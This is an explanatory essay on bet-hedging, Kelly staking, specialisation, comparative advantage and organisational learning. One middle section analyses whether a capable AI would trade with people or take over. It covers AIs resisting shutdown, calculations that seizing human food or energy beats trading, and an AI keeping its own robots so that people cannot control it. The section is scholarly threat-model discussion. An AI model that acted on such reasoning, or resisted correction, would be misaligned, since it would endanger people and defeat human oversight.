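The number of specialists in nature is also a poor guide to whether specialising is a good long-term strategy. Natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring now, and it can push a lineage towards a narrow diet even if species with narrow diets soon go extinct. Evolution has no equivalent of an investor's ability to compare today's higher return with the risk of being stranded later.

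## How should resources be spread when conditions cannot be predicted?

Birds whose seeds are all small one year and all large the next do best with a medium-sized beak, because the population's growth over the two years depends on the product of its yearly intakes rather than their average. Growth compounds in the same way for anything that reinvests what it has, such as a yeast colony, a gambler who keeps betting his winnings or a firm that puts its profits back into the business.

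The case for hedging is stronger if the workshop owner can buy next season's tools only with this season's takings. An owner who bets on one material is then ruined the first time the guess is wrong, while one who buys two half-sized tools, one for each material, has something to reinvest every season.

### Why the product matters more than the average

*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) examines an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. One type of organism specialises in good years and another in bad years, while a third strategy produces both types in equal numbers. The table shows the factor by which each population multiplies in a year.

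| Strategy | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Bad-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Even mixture | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

Suppose each population starts with 100 members. After one good year and one bad year, in either order, there are 58 good-year specialists, 60 bad-year specialists and 63 members of the mixture. The geometric mean is the constant yearly factor that would give the same result. For the bad-year specialist it is the square root of 0.60 × 1.00, or 0.775. Over many years, about half will be good, so each population's size will tend to follow its geometric mean. The mixture therefore does best, although the bad-year specialist has a higher arithmetic mean.

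Biologists call this long-run factor geometric-mean fitness. Bet-hedging raises it while lowering the arithmetic mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to do this. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual copes moderately well with all conditions, like the workshop's general tool. In diversifying bet-hedging, a parent produces offspring of different kinds, like the pair of half-sized tools.

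Both work by reducing variation. If μ is the arithmetic mean of the yearly factor and σ² its variance, then approximately

geometric mean = μ × exp(−σ²/2μ²)

The bad-year specialist's growth factor has a variance of 0.04, which lowers its yearly growth by about 3%. The mixture's growth factor hardly varies, so it loses almost no growth.

With larger swings, the arithmetic mean can show a gain while the geometric mean shows a loss. The teaching site Fight Finance uses an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, in which each dollar invested becomes $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability. The arithmetic mean is 1.5 and the geometric mean is 0.9. Someone who starts with a dollar and reinvests everything 100 times ends with about $400 quadrillion on average, but a few extraordinarily lucky investors account for nearly all of that average. The chance of finishing with more than the original dollar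 is only 18%, and an investor with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with a few thousandths of a cent.

Spreading resources across two options can even succeed when either option alone would fail. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, give the example of a cabbage butterfly that can lay its eggs in two habitats. One is rich, but grazing animals destroy almost everything there in one year out of three. The other is safe but poor.

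| Share of eggs in the rich habitat | Growth in a good year | Growth in a grazed year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 62% | 3.37 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| All | 5.00 | 0.005 | 3.34 | 0.50 |

A population that used only one of the habitats would dwindle, but one that lays 62% of its eggs in the rich habitat and the rest in the safe one typically grows by 45% a year. The eggs in the safe habitat let it recover from grazing, and those in the rich habitat let it benefit from good years.

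### How much should a gambler stake?

In 1956, John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should bet when the odds are favourable and the winnings go into the next bet. Suppose the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as a loss costs. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* shows that betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth. But it leaves the gambler only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets.

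Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate. If the gambler stakes a share *f* of current wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so with a probability *p* of winning, the average growth per bet is

G = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Raising the stake slightly adds p/(1 + f) to this through wins and takes away (1 − p)/(1 − f) through losses. The best stake is where these are equal, which gives

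f = 2p − 1

A gambler with a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet should stake 20% of their current money each time, and will typically grow richer by about 2% a bet. Over ten bets with six wins and four losses, $100 becomes $122. With a stake of 10% it becomes $116, with 40% it falls to $98, and with 60% it falls to $43. The odds are favourable in every case, so the losses at 40% and 60% come from staking too much.

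The best stake rises with the gambler's certainty.

| Chance of winning | Best stake | Typical growth per bet | Chance of surviving ten bets if staking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 50% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 89% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As long as a loss would take the whole stake, the gambler should keep something back at any level of certainty below 100%.

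In practice, nobody knows the chance of winning exactly. If the gambler believes it is 60% when it is really 55%, staking 20% produces no growth, and the ideal stake would have been 10%. Tal and Tran (2020) note in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that gamblers and investors often stake only a fraction of Kelly's amount, partly because they estimate the odds from past data and partly because the full amount can cause very large losses along the way. Even when the 60% is correct, a gambler who stakes 20% has a somewhat less than even chance of losing half the starting money at some point. Staking 10% cuts that chance to roughly one in ten and keeps three-quarters of the growth.

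### Seeds that stay in the ground

Many desert plants live for a single season and leave only seeds. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted after the first rain and a drought followed, its whole line would die out. In 1966, the biologist Dan Cohen modelled what fraction of the seeds should sprout each year.

In a simple version of the model, a good year comes with probability *p*, and each seed that sprouts in one leaves *Y* seeds. In a bad year it leaves none. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year with probability *s*. The share of seeds that should sprout to give the highest geometric mean is

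g = (pY − s)/(Y − s)

Suppose 60% of years are good, a sprouting seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and half of the dormant seeds survive each year. About 58% of the seeds should sprout. The population then multiplies by 6 in a good year, shrinks to about a fifth in a bad one, and typically grows by 57% a year. If every seed sprouted, the average growth would be higher, but the first bad year would end the line. When a sprouting seed leaves a very large number of seeds in a good year, the share that should sprout is close to the chance of a good year.

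A dormant seed is like a firm that waits to invest, but the delay can help the plant even if it brings no new information, because the plant's seeds sprout in different years.

The best field evidence comes from annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of records from its research site, Tumamoc. In species whose success varied more from year to year, mainly because they were more sensitive to rainfall, a smaller share of seeds sprouted, as Cohen's reasoning implies.

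Cuello, Gremer and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019), using 30 years of data on 10 species. For each species, they calculated the share of seeds that would have to sprout for a population to resist invasion by plants with any other share. These predictions explained 69% of the variation in the observed shares.

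The survival of dormant seeds, which ranged from 27% to 83% a year, mattered most to how many seeds a species held back. Species whose dormant seeds survived better held back more. Species that made the most of wet years also held back more, and those that could reproduce in dry years held back fewer. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 10 species. The model also typically predicted more sprouting than Cuello and colleagues observed, so it understates how many seeds the plants hold back.

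*Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals (2016)* reports an experiment in which seeds of eight species went through different combinations of summer weather, sprouting conditions and starting dates. Many living seeds did not sprout under any combination, and usually fewer than half sprouted. This makes it less likely that waiting for the right temperature or enough rain fully explains why seeds stay dormant.

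Genetic differences between seeds could also produce a mixture, and Tal and Tran point out that biologists often struggle to rule this out in the wild. But a plant can spread its risks without genetic differences. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) describes how genetically identical seeds of the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis* sprout at different times, which could protect some of them from an unpredictable lethal stress.

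### What is a forecast worth?

Kelly's gambler can be thought of as betting on both sides. If a winning bet returns twice its stake, betting 20% of the money on heads and keeping 80% gives the same result as betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The best split gives each side a share equal to its probability of winning, so this one is best when heads has a 60% chance.

A gambler who knew the result of every even-money coin toss in advance would double their money each time. If they knew only that heads comes up 60% of the time, their money would grow by 2% a bet. In Kelly's formula, as Tal and Tran present it, the difference between these two growth rates, measured in logarithms, equals the entropy of the probabilities, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The value of a forecast is therefore the amount by which it reduces entropy. A forecast that is right four times in five would raise the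 gambler's growth from 2% to about 23% a bet.

Weak forecasts are also useful here, although one that was right three times in five was no use to the workshop owner. A gambler who is 70% sure of heads will bet on heads whichever side such a forecast predicts, but can stake 56% of their money when it predicts heads and 22% when it predicts tails, instead of 40% every time. Growth rises from 8.6% to 10.4% per bet. A forecast too weak to change which of two fixed options someone chooses can still help them decide how much to commit.

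In 2010, Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann extended this result to living things. A plant may have a cue about the coming season, such as the amount of early rain. They showed that the cue can raise the long-run growth rate by at most the amount of information it carries about the season, and in some simple cases by exactly that amount.

This limit assumes that all individuals receive the same cue. When each senses its surroundings separately, some by chance get a better signal and multiply faster. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found that individually sensed signals on average increase fitness by more than the amount of information they carry. Collecting information can also take energy or time, and *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues that an organism may then do better without it.

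### Samuelson's objection

If the betting goes on long enough, Kelly's rule will almost certainly lead to more wealth than any substantially different rule. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, accepted this but denied that everyone should therefore follow the rule. An unlikely outcome can still matter a lot if it is very good or very bad, and how much it matters depends on the person.

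How much to stake when the 60% bet can be repeated depends on how a person values money. Someone who values it by its logarithm, so that each doubling is equally welcome, should stake Kelly's 20% of their wealth. A bolder person who values money by its square root should stake 38%, even though wealth typically hardly grows at that rate. A more cautious person who wants to minimise the average of 1 divided by final wealth should stake 10%. These stakes are the same for ten bets as for ten thousand, so a longer horizon does not bring the three closer to agreement.

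Samuelson had raised a related objection to reasoning from long runs. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts how he offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take 100 such bets. Samuelson argued that repeating a bet does not make it safe, because the possible loss grows. Over 100 tosses, the chance of losing money overall is only about one in 2,300, but the most the colleague could lose rises from $100 to $10,000.

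Defenders of Kelly's rule reply that a person lives through one sequence of bets and cannot collect the average over all possible sequences. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* makes this case and criticises economists for letting people choose any way of valuing money, which it argues can justify recklessness. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but argues that the rule remains useful because, for example, it gives the highest median wealth and takes the least time to reach a large target.

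Samuelson seems right that investors may accept the mathematics of Kelly's rule and still want something other than what it achieves. His objection has less force in biology, because a lineage has no preferences. Okabe and Yoshimura note that natural selection settles the trade-off there, and over a long enough time the lineages with faster typical growth will usually be the ones that remain.

But "long enough" can be very long. After 100 of the 60% bets, a gambler who staked 10% has about a 30% chance of being richer than one who staked 20%. After 1,000 bets the chance is still about 6%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait is much longer for risky ventures than for low-risk ones.

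Kelly's rule can still be the best choice over a short horizon if the aim is to finish ahead of a rival. Tal and Tran modelled two lineages that face the same sequence of environments, where the larger lineage at the end wins if it has not died out. They found that when the risk of extinction is low and both lineages follow Kelly's rule, neither gains by changing, however long the contest lasts. But against a rival that follows another rule, the best strategy depends on that rule and on the length of the contest.

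### Does faster growth mean better survival?

A lineage with a high geometric mean growth rate can still die out in an early run of bad years. Okabe and Yoshimura therefore looked for the strategy least likely to leave a population below some low level after a long time. That strategy maximises the mean of log growth divided by the standard deviation of log growth, so it favours steadier growth.

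By this measure, the cabbage butterfly should lay 41% of its eggs in the rich habitat instead of 62%. The population would typically grow by 36% a year instead of 45%, but 42% of it would remain after a grazed year instead of 27%. For the 60% bet, the best stake by the same measure is zero, which suits a gambler who cares only about not going broke but is poor advice for anyone who also wants to get richer.

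In 2025, Okabe and colleagues tested the geometric mean by simulating a million populations of each of the two specialists and of the mixture. Each population started with 100 individuals, and each individual had a random whole number of offspring. The mixture survived more often for about the first 30 generations. After 40, the bad-year specialist did better, even though its geometric mean is lower.

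The reversal happens because all three populations are shrinking. The mixture loses about a fifth of its members every year, good or bad, so it has little chance of lasting. The bad-year specialist loses more in good years but holds steady in bad ones, so a run of bad years can keep it going. In another comparison, Okabe and colleagues gave three populations the same geometric mean growth rate of 0.775, and the one whose growth varied most survived best after generation 15. Variation in growth can therefore help a population that would otherwise be certain to decline.

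Okabe and colleagues call the differences between the strategies extremely small, and hardly one population in a hundred could still be alive by generation 40. They did not study populations with a geometric mean above 1. In another of their examples, with one steady and one variable habitat, spreading offspring between them gave the best survival, close to what the geometric mean would suggest. So the finding is a reason to distrust small differences in geometric mean, especially in small or declining populations, but it does not undermine the general case for hedging.

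### When is it right to commit everything?

Kelly's gambler always keeps some money back because a loss takes the whole stake. If a loss takes only part of the stake, betting everything can be best even when a win isn't certain. Suppose a win still doubles the stake but a loss takes only half of it, as when a firm can sell a failed investment for half its cost. The gambler should then stake 80% of the money if the chance of winning is 60%, and all of it if the chance is at least two-thirds.

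The same is true of the organisms in the simulations. Each type of specialist keeps more than half its numbers in the wrong kind of year, so a mixture is best only in a fairly narrow range, when between 36% and 61% of years are bad. Above that range, the best strategy is to produce only bad-year specialists, and below it, only good-year specialists.

Stakes do not always compound. Someone who bets $10 each week out of a salary gains $2 a week on average from the 60% bet, and a loss does not reduce next week's stake. After 1,000 weeks the total gain will almost certainly be close to $2,000, so the arithmetic mean is the right guide, and the gambler should bet the full $10 every time. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that people adjust to this difference. When gambles multiplied their wealth, their choices were close to those of someone who values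 money by its logarithm, and when gambles added to it, they came close to maximising the average.

A strategy that maximises the arithmetic mean can still be cautious. Haaland and colleagues give the example of a small bird in winter, which escapes predators more easily when it is light but starves if it has too little fat to last the night. When the weather is unpredictable, carrying extra fat gives the bird its best average chance of survival, because too little fat is much worse than too much.

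A group can also commit fully if its members' risks are independent. Suppose each individual has a 60% chance of leaving two offspring and otherwise leaves none. If all of them depend on the same weather, a population of 100 either doubles or dies out each generation, and has a 99.4% chance of dying out within ten generations. If each faces its own risk, the population grows by about 20% a generation and has almost no chance of ever dying out. The geneticist John Gillespie expressed this by making the penalty for variation inversely proportional to population size.

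For the same reason, an investor who owns small shares in a hundred unrelated companies can reasonably want each of them to stake everything on its best project. Employees can't spread the risk of losing their jobs this way, so they have reason to want their company to keep something in reserve. The investor is also less safe than they seem if the companies all depend on the same price or customer, because a single setback could then ruin most of them at once.

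## When does specialising and trading beat doing everything oneself?

An investor with shares in many companies can let each one commit fully, and people can commit to a single trade for a similar reason. A shoemaker can make only shoes as long as neighbours will exchange bread and firewood for them. Trade lets people specialise much more narrowly than they could alone, but it makes them depend on partners who might stop trading or take what they want by force.

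### Why specialists get more done

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop in which ten men, each doing only a few of the steps, made 48,000 pins a day. He thought a man working alone could hardly have made 20. He attributed the difference to specialised workers improving with practice, losing no time changing between tasks, and being more likely to invent machines for a task they do all day.

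The economist Sherwin Rosen added in 1983 that a skill takes the same effort to learn however much its owner uses it. Suppose two people each work 2,000 hours a year, and both need carpentry and bookkeeping done. Keeping up either skill takes 200 hours a year, and anyone who does both jobs loses another 250 hours switching between them. If each person does both jobs, each has 1,350 hours left for useful work. If one does all the carpentry and the other all the bookkeeping, each has 1,800 hours, a third more. The two could have started with identical talents and become different only because they specialised.

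### What stops people specialising further

Smith also argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. In the Scottish Highlands of his day, a farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family, because too few people lived nearby to keep a baker busy.

George Stigler applied this idea to firms in 1951. Suppose a cloth firm can dye its own cloth for $10 a bolt and needs 300 bolts a year. A specialised dye works would cost $9,000 a year to run plus $4 a bolt. With four such customers, it would have to charge $11.50 a bolt to cover its costs, so nobody would open one. With five it could match the firms' own cost of $10, and with ten it could charge $7. Stigler expected firms in a young industry to do most things themselves, hand some of them to specialists as the industry grew, and take them back if it declined. Even with six customers, a dye works would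 depend heavily on each of them, so fear of hold-up could delay its opening until the market grew further.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the difficulty of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. Specialists have to pass on information, wait for one another and trust one another to do their share. A big city, for example, has enough patients for its paediatricians to divide the field more finely, yet many of them do much the same work.

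To illustrate their argument, suppose each member of a team of *n* people produces 12√n but loses some output to coordinating with each of the others. The 12√n term grows with *n* because a larger team lets everyone concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Team size | Output per person if each colleague costs 2 | Output per person if each colleague costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 |
| 9 | 20 | 28 |
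| 16 | 18 | 33 |
| 36 | 2 | 37 |

At the higher coordination cost, the best team has nine members. Halving that cost raises the best size to 36 and nearly doubles output per person. Becker and Murphy also argued that growing knowledge makes specialising more valuable, which encourages larger teams even if the coordination cost doesn't fall. Teams of specialised AI agents face a similar trade-off because they also have to pass information to one another.

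### Trading with someone who is better at everything

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task. Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 100 repairs an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 10 repairs. The AI gives up one design for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design, so the person has what economists call a comparative advantage in repairs.

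If one repair trades for half a design, a person can spend an hour making ten repairs and trade them for five designs, instead of making one design in that hour. The AI spends three minutes making the five designs and receives ten repairs that would have taken it six minutes.

| Designs paid for each repair | What the person earns in an hour | AI time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 design | 5.4 minutes |
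| 0.5 | 5 designs | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 10 designs | None |

Any price in this range leaves both at least as well off as before, but comparative advantage does not determine which price they will agree on. The price will be near one design if many AIs want repairs and few people can do them, and near a tenth of a design if many people compete for a little repair work.

Japan went from almost no trade to nearly free trade after ending more than 200 years of near-isolation in the late 1850s, a change economists rarely see in a whole country. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) estimated how much more income the Japanese would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what trade would have let them consume. They took the country's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled them back to allow for growth, and valued them at pre-opening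 prices. The gain was at most 8 to 9% of national income.

This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that Japan could shift its workers into silk and tea without raising the cost of making those goods. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woollens and muskets, whose earlier prices Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate from a few records. The figure also leaves out any effect of trade on later growth, which they thought was probably much larger. An earlier estimate by J. Richard Huber put the gain as high as 65%, but it relied on urban workers' wages and covered years in which Japan was importing Western technology. Bernhofen and Brown (2012) used a different method and estimated that stopping trade would have reduced Japan's productive capacity by 6.3 to 7.7%.

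### Would a capable AI rather trade than take over?

Some writers think that comparative advantage could prevent conflict between people and AIs with different goals. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or reprogram it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first.

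Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. If both sides attack, each ends up with 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

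Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine formula for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two can repeat it. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking. They think a simple right not to be switched off would help less, because people would give something up to grant it and get little in return, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it.

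The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would only mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, and the AI should attack. Trading beats attacking only if the discount factor from one trade to the next is above 0.9994. For an AI that trades every day, that is a yearly discount factor above about 0.80, which is not very demanding. An AI that trades once a year would have to care about next year almost exactly as much as this one.

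Each side also has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and it believes that people may attack at the start, trading is its better choice only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, trading is better up to a chance of five in six. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a possible outcome of their game, and argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

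They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. A 1999 survey found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But peaceful neighbours may just trade more. A very capable AI might also be able to do without humans more easily than either side could do without the other in most of these cases.

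### What happens when the person needs to eat?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's argument relies on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist. People still sent horses to glue factories when cars arrived. The argument also doesn't show that European settlers would have been richer trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land may have been worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it.

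This objection is partly about wages. In our example, an hour of a person's repairs saves the AI six minutes, so the AI will never pay more for that hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If AI time is scarce and sells for $1,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour. *AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the value of human work but accepts that guaranteed work may not pay enough to buy food.

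Low wages would matter less if prices fell with them. At 2 cents a design, a person could buy ten designs with an hour's work instead of making one. But growing food takes land and energy, and if AIs compete for them, food prices may rise while wages fall. People who own land or shares could live on the income from them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore asks how people without capital would survive. It responds in part to an online tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to show how people could still gain from trade with AIs that are better than them at everything.

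*Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage shows only that trading is at least as good as being left alone, not that it is better than killing the other party and taking its property.

We can test this by adding the person's food to the example. In an eight-hour day the person does 80 repairs, which saves the AI 24 minutes if it trades half a design for each repair. The person's food for the day contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy. If the AI draws one kilowatt and can turn all of that energy into electricity, the food would run it for about 2.3 hours. Taking the food would therefore gain the AI nearly six times as much as trading, even before counting the land and fuel used to grow it.

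The gap is wider in an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI saves 10 joules by trading two hamburgers for a video the person made, but it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

Salib and Goldstein accept this reasoning for an AI that is short of energy, which would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think an AI short of specialised chips would be different, because people don't need those chips to live. It could hire people to maintain its servers, pay them in things it can spare, and save its chips for work that only it can do. They suggest that a powerful AI might also build fusion reactors so that it was no longer short of energy.

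This is a good answer in the short run, when the number of chips is fixed. Over a longer period, an AI could use land and electricity to make more chips, and would then want the resources that people live on. The case for peaceful trade is therefore strongest while chips are hard to make and people still help make them.

An AI might not spare people even if doing so took very little of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about half a billionth of the sunlight it collected by leaving a gap for the Earth. That is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he would probably refuse to give. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than what it would make with the same sunlight.

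### When does taking pay better than making?

Ricardo's theory leaves out force, but other economists have modelled it. In the early 1990s, Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied parties who divide their resources between producing things and arming themselves, with nobody to enforce property rights. How much each party keeps depends on its strength in a fight.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and people have 100. Each unit spent on production makes one unit of output, and each side's share of the combined output equals its share of total fighting strength. The table shows the outcome when each side chooses its best response to the other.

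| Strength the AI gets from each unit, compared with people | AI's spending on arms | AI's final output | People's final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 232 | 537 | 232 |
| 8 times | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| 100 times | 31 | 939 | 31 |

People spend all 100 units on arms in every case. If the two sides fight equally well, people end up with more than twice what they could have produced in peace, because they give up little by arming while the AI has a lot to lose. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It disappears once the AI gets more than eight times as much fighting strength from each unit than people do, and at a hundred times as much, people end up with less than a third of what they could have produced in peace.

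The AI also ends up with less than the 1,000 it could have produced if nobody had armed. Both sides would therefore prefer secure property when the AI is a much better fighter. But if people disarmed first, the AI could take everything with almost no arms, so its promise alone would not protect them. Adding trade to the model would make peace more valuable to both sides, but a gain of the size Bernhofen and Brown found in Japan would not outweigh the chance to take everything so easily.

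Skaperdas showed that two parties may remain peaceful even in a single encounter with no property rights, if fighting is not very effective. But in some of these peaceful outcomes one side dominates the other, so people could avoid a war with AIs and still end up with very little.

An example in Salib and Goldstein's article raises the same worry. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would be better off with any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If instead the AI has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76% and people expect 4%, so a settlement might leave people with anything between 4% and 24%. Avoiding war would still save a fifth of all resources, but people would bargain from a much weaker position. If the AI could win without destroying anything, the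 two sides would have nothing to gain by settling.

A settlement is also hard to keep if the AI is growing stronger, because it can demand better terms later, much as the carmaker can once its supplier has bought the die. People who foresee this may attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to stop AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest preparing ways to cripple chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

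### Could property protect people whose work is worthless?

Guive's *The case for AI property rights* argues that people could be safe even if AIs had no use for their labour. If a group of AIs seized everything humans owned, every AI would have to wonder whether it would be next, and would have less reason to work and invest. Guive compares this with Alaska, whose total wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could easily defeat Alaska, but they leave its property alone mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to protect the property system.

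The protection would fail if one AI became far more powerful than everyone else, because it would have no other AIs to reassure. Guive puts the chance of rapid self-improvement, which might produce such an AI, at 5 to 10%. The protection would also fail if AIs could coordinate so well that they did not need property rights, or if they agreed to respect property only among themselves.

History gives some reason to fear that last possibility. The Cherokees lost their land although they had treaties with the American government. Guive argues that their removal was costly, partly because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers. But white Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, so seizing one group's property need not destroy everyone else's trust. Guive concludes that the danger is greatest when a separate and much more powerful society appears suddenly. AIs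 that join the economy gradually, in firms that also employ and belong to people, would find it harder to single out people's property in this way.

An AI could also avoid trade without taking anything from anyone, by doing its own repairs. If the AI in our example buys 80 repairs a day, it saves 24 minutes, or a sixtieth of a day. Suppose it has given up its own repair robots and loses a whole day's work whenever people refuse to help. Trading then loses it more time than it saves if people refuse more often than one day in sixty. An AI that expected people to use repairs to control it might prefer to keep its robots. It would be more willing to rely on people if it could buy from many who were unlikely all to refuse at once.

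## Why do organisations get stuck in what they already do well?

Practice makes specialised workers more productive, but it can also stop a firm from changing. As a firm gets better at its usual method, unfamiliar methods look worse by comparison, even those that would work better once the firm had learned them.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) argued that organisations must balance exploration, which means trying uncertain alternatives, with exploitation, which means using the best one already known. He argued that organisations which learn from their results will drift towards exploitation, because its rewards are clearer and quicker. A sales team finds out within weeks whether a price cut worked, while a research laboratory may wait ten years for a result, and another department may get the benefit.

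### March's simulation

March built a computer model of an organisation trying to understand its surroundings. Reality has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. The organisation has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about every feature: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. It also has a "code", the rules and accepted wisdom it teaches its members. The code starts with no opinions.

In each round of March's model, where the code contains a view that differs from a member's own, the member adopts the code's view with a fixed probability. The code may also shift to the majority view among members who are right about more features than it is. Nobody observes reality directly, so the code can absorb these members' mistakes along with their knowledge.

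Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops. March ran each version of the model 80 times and measured how much of reality the code had right at that point. The code was more accurate when members learned from it slowly, and by far the most accurate when it also changed quickly.

Slow learners help because the code can improve only by incorporating members' beliefs that differ from it. Suppose most of the best-informed members happen to be wrong about one feature, and their error enters the code. If everyone conforms at once, nobody is left with the correct view and the error is permanent, but if they conform slowly, some members will still be right when the code next changes.

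A mixture of fast and slow learners also produced a more accurate code than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. But the slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge while the fast ones gained most from it, so no member had a reason to learn slowly.

Staff turnover can have the same effect. In one version, each departing member's replacement starts with random beliefs. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already. Modest turnover made the code more accurate when members learned quickly, but less accurate when they learned slowly, because people left before the organisation had used what they knew.

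Turnover matters most when reality changes. March gave each feature of reality a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then declined until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody could notice that reality had changed. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving per round, the code stayed moderately accurate. March notes that this depends on whom the organisation hires, since recruits whose beliefs already match the code add little.

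The model is too simple to estimate how much turnover a real company needs, because its members never test a belief for themselves or talk to each other. But it shows that agreement can stop an organisation from learning even when every member is trying to learn.

### How practice makes a better method look worse

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) called a related problem the competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and gets better at it. As a result, it gains too little experience with a superior procedure to make that one worth using.

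The learning curve, which Levitt and March describe, lets us work through an example. Studies of aircraft production from the 1930s onwards found that the labour cost of each airframe fell as a manufacturer built more of them, roughly according to

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−a)

Suppose *a* is about 0.32, so that the cost of a unit falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. A firm's first unit cost $100 by its old method. With a new method, the first unit would cost $60 and costs would fall at the same rate, so the new method is 40% cheaper at any given level of experience.

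| Units already made by the old method | Cost of the next unit, old method | Cost of the first unit, new method | Units still to make before switching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $46 | $60 | 6 |
| 100 | $23 | $60 | 90 |
| 1,000 | $11 | $60 | 976 |

A firm that learns of the new method after making three units will probably switch, because its fourth unit would cost $64 by the old method. If it learns of the new method after ten units, the new method looks worse. If it learns after 1,000, it would have to make about 200 units by the new method before one cost less than the $11 it pays now. A manager who ordered a trial run of 50 would see the cost fall only to $17, and would conclude from accurate figures that the old method was better.

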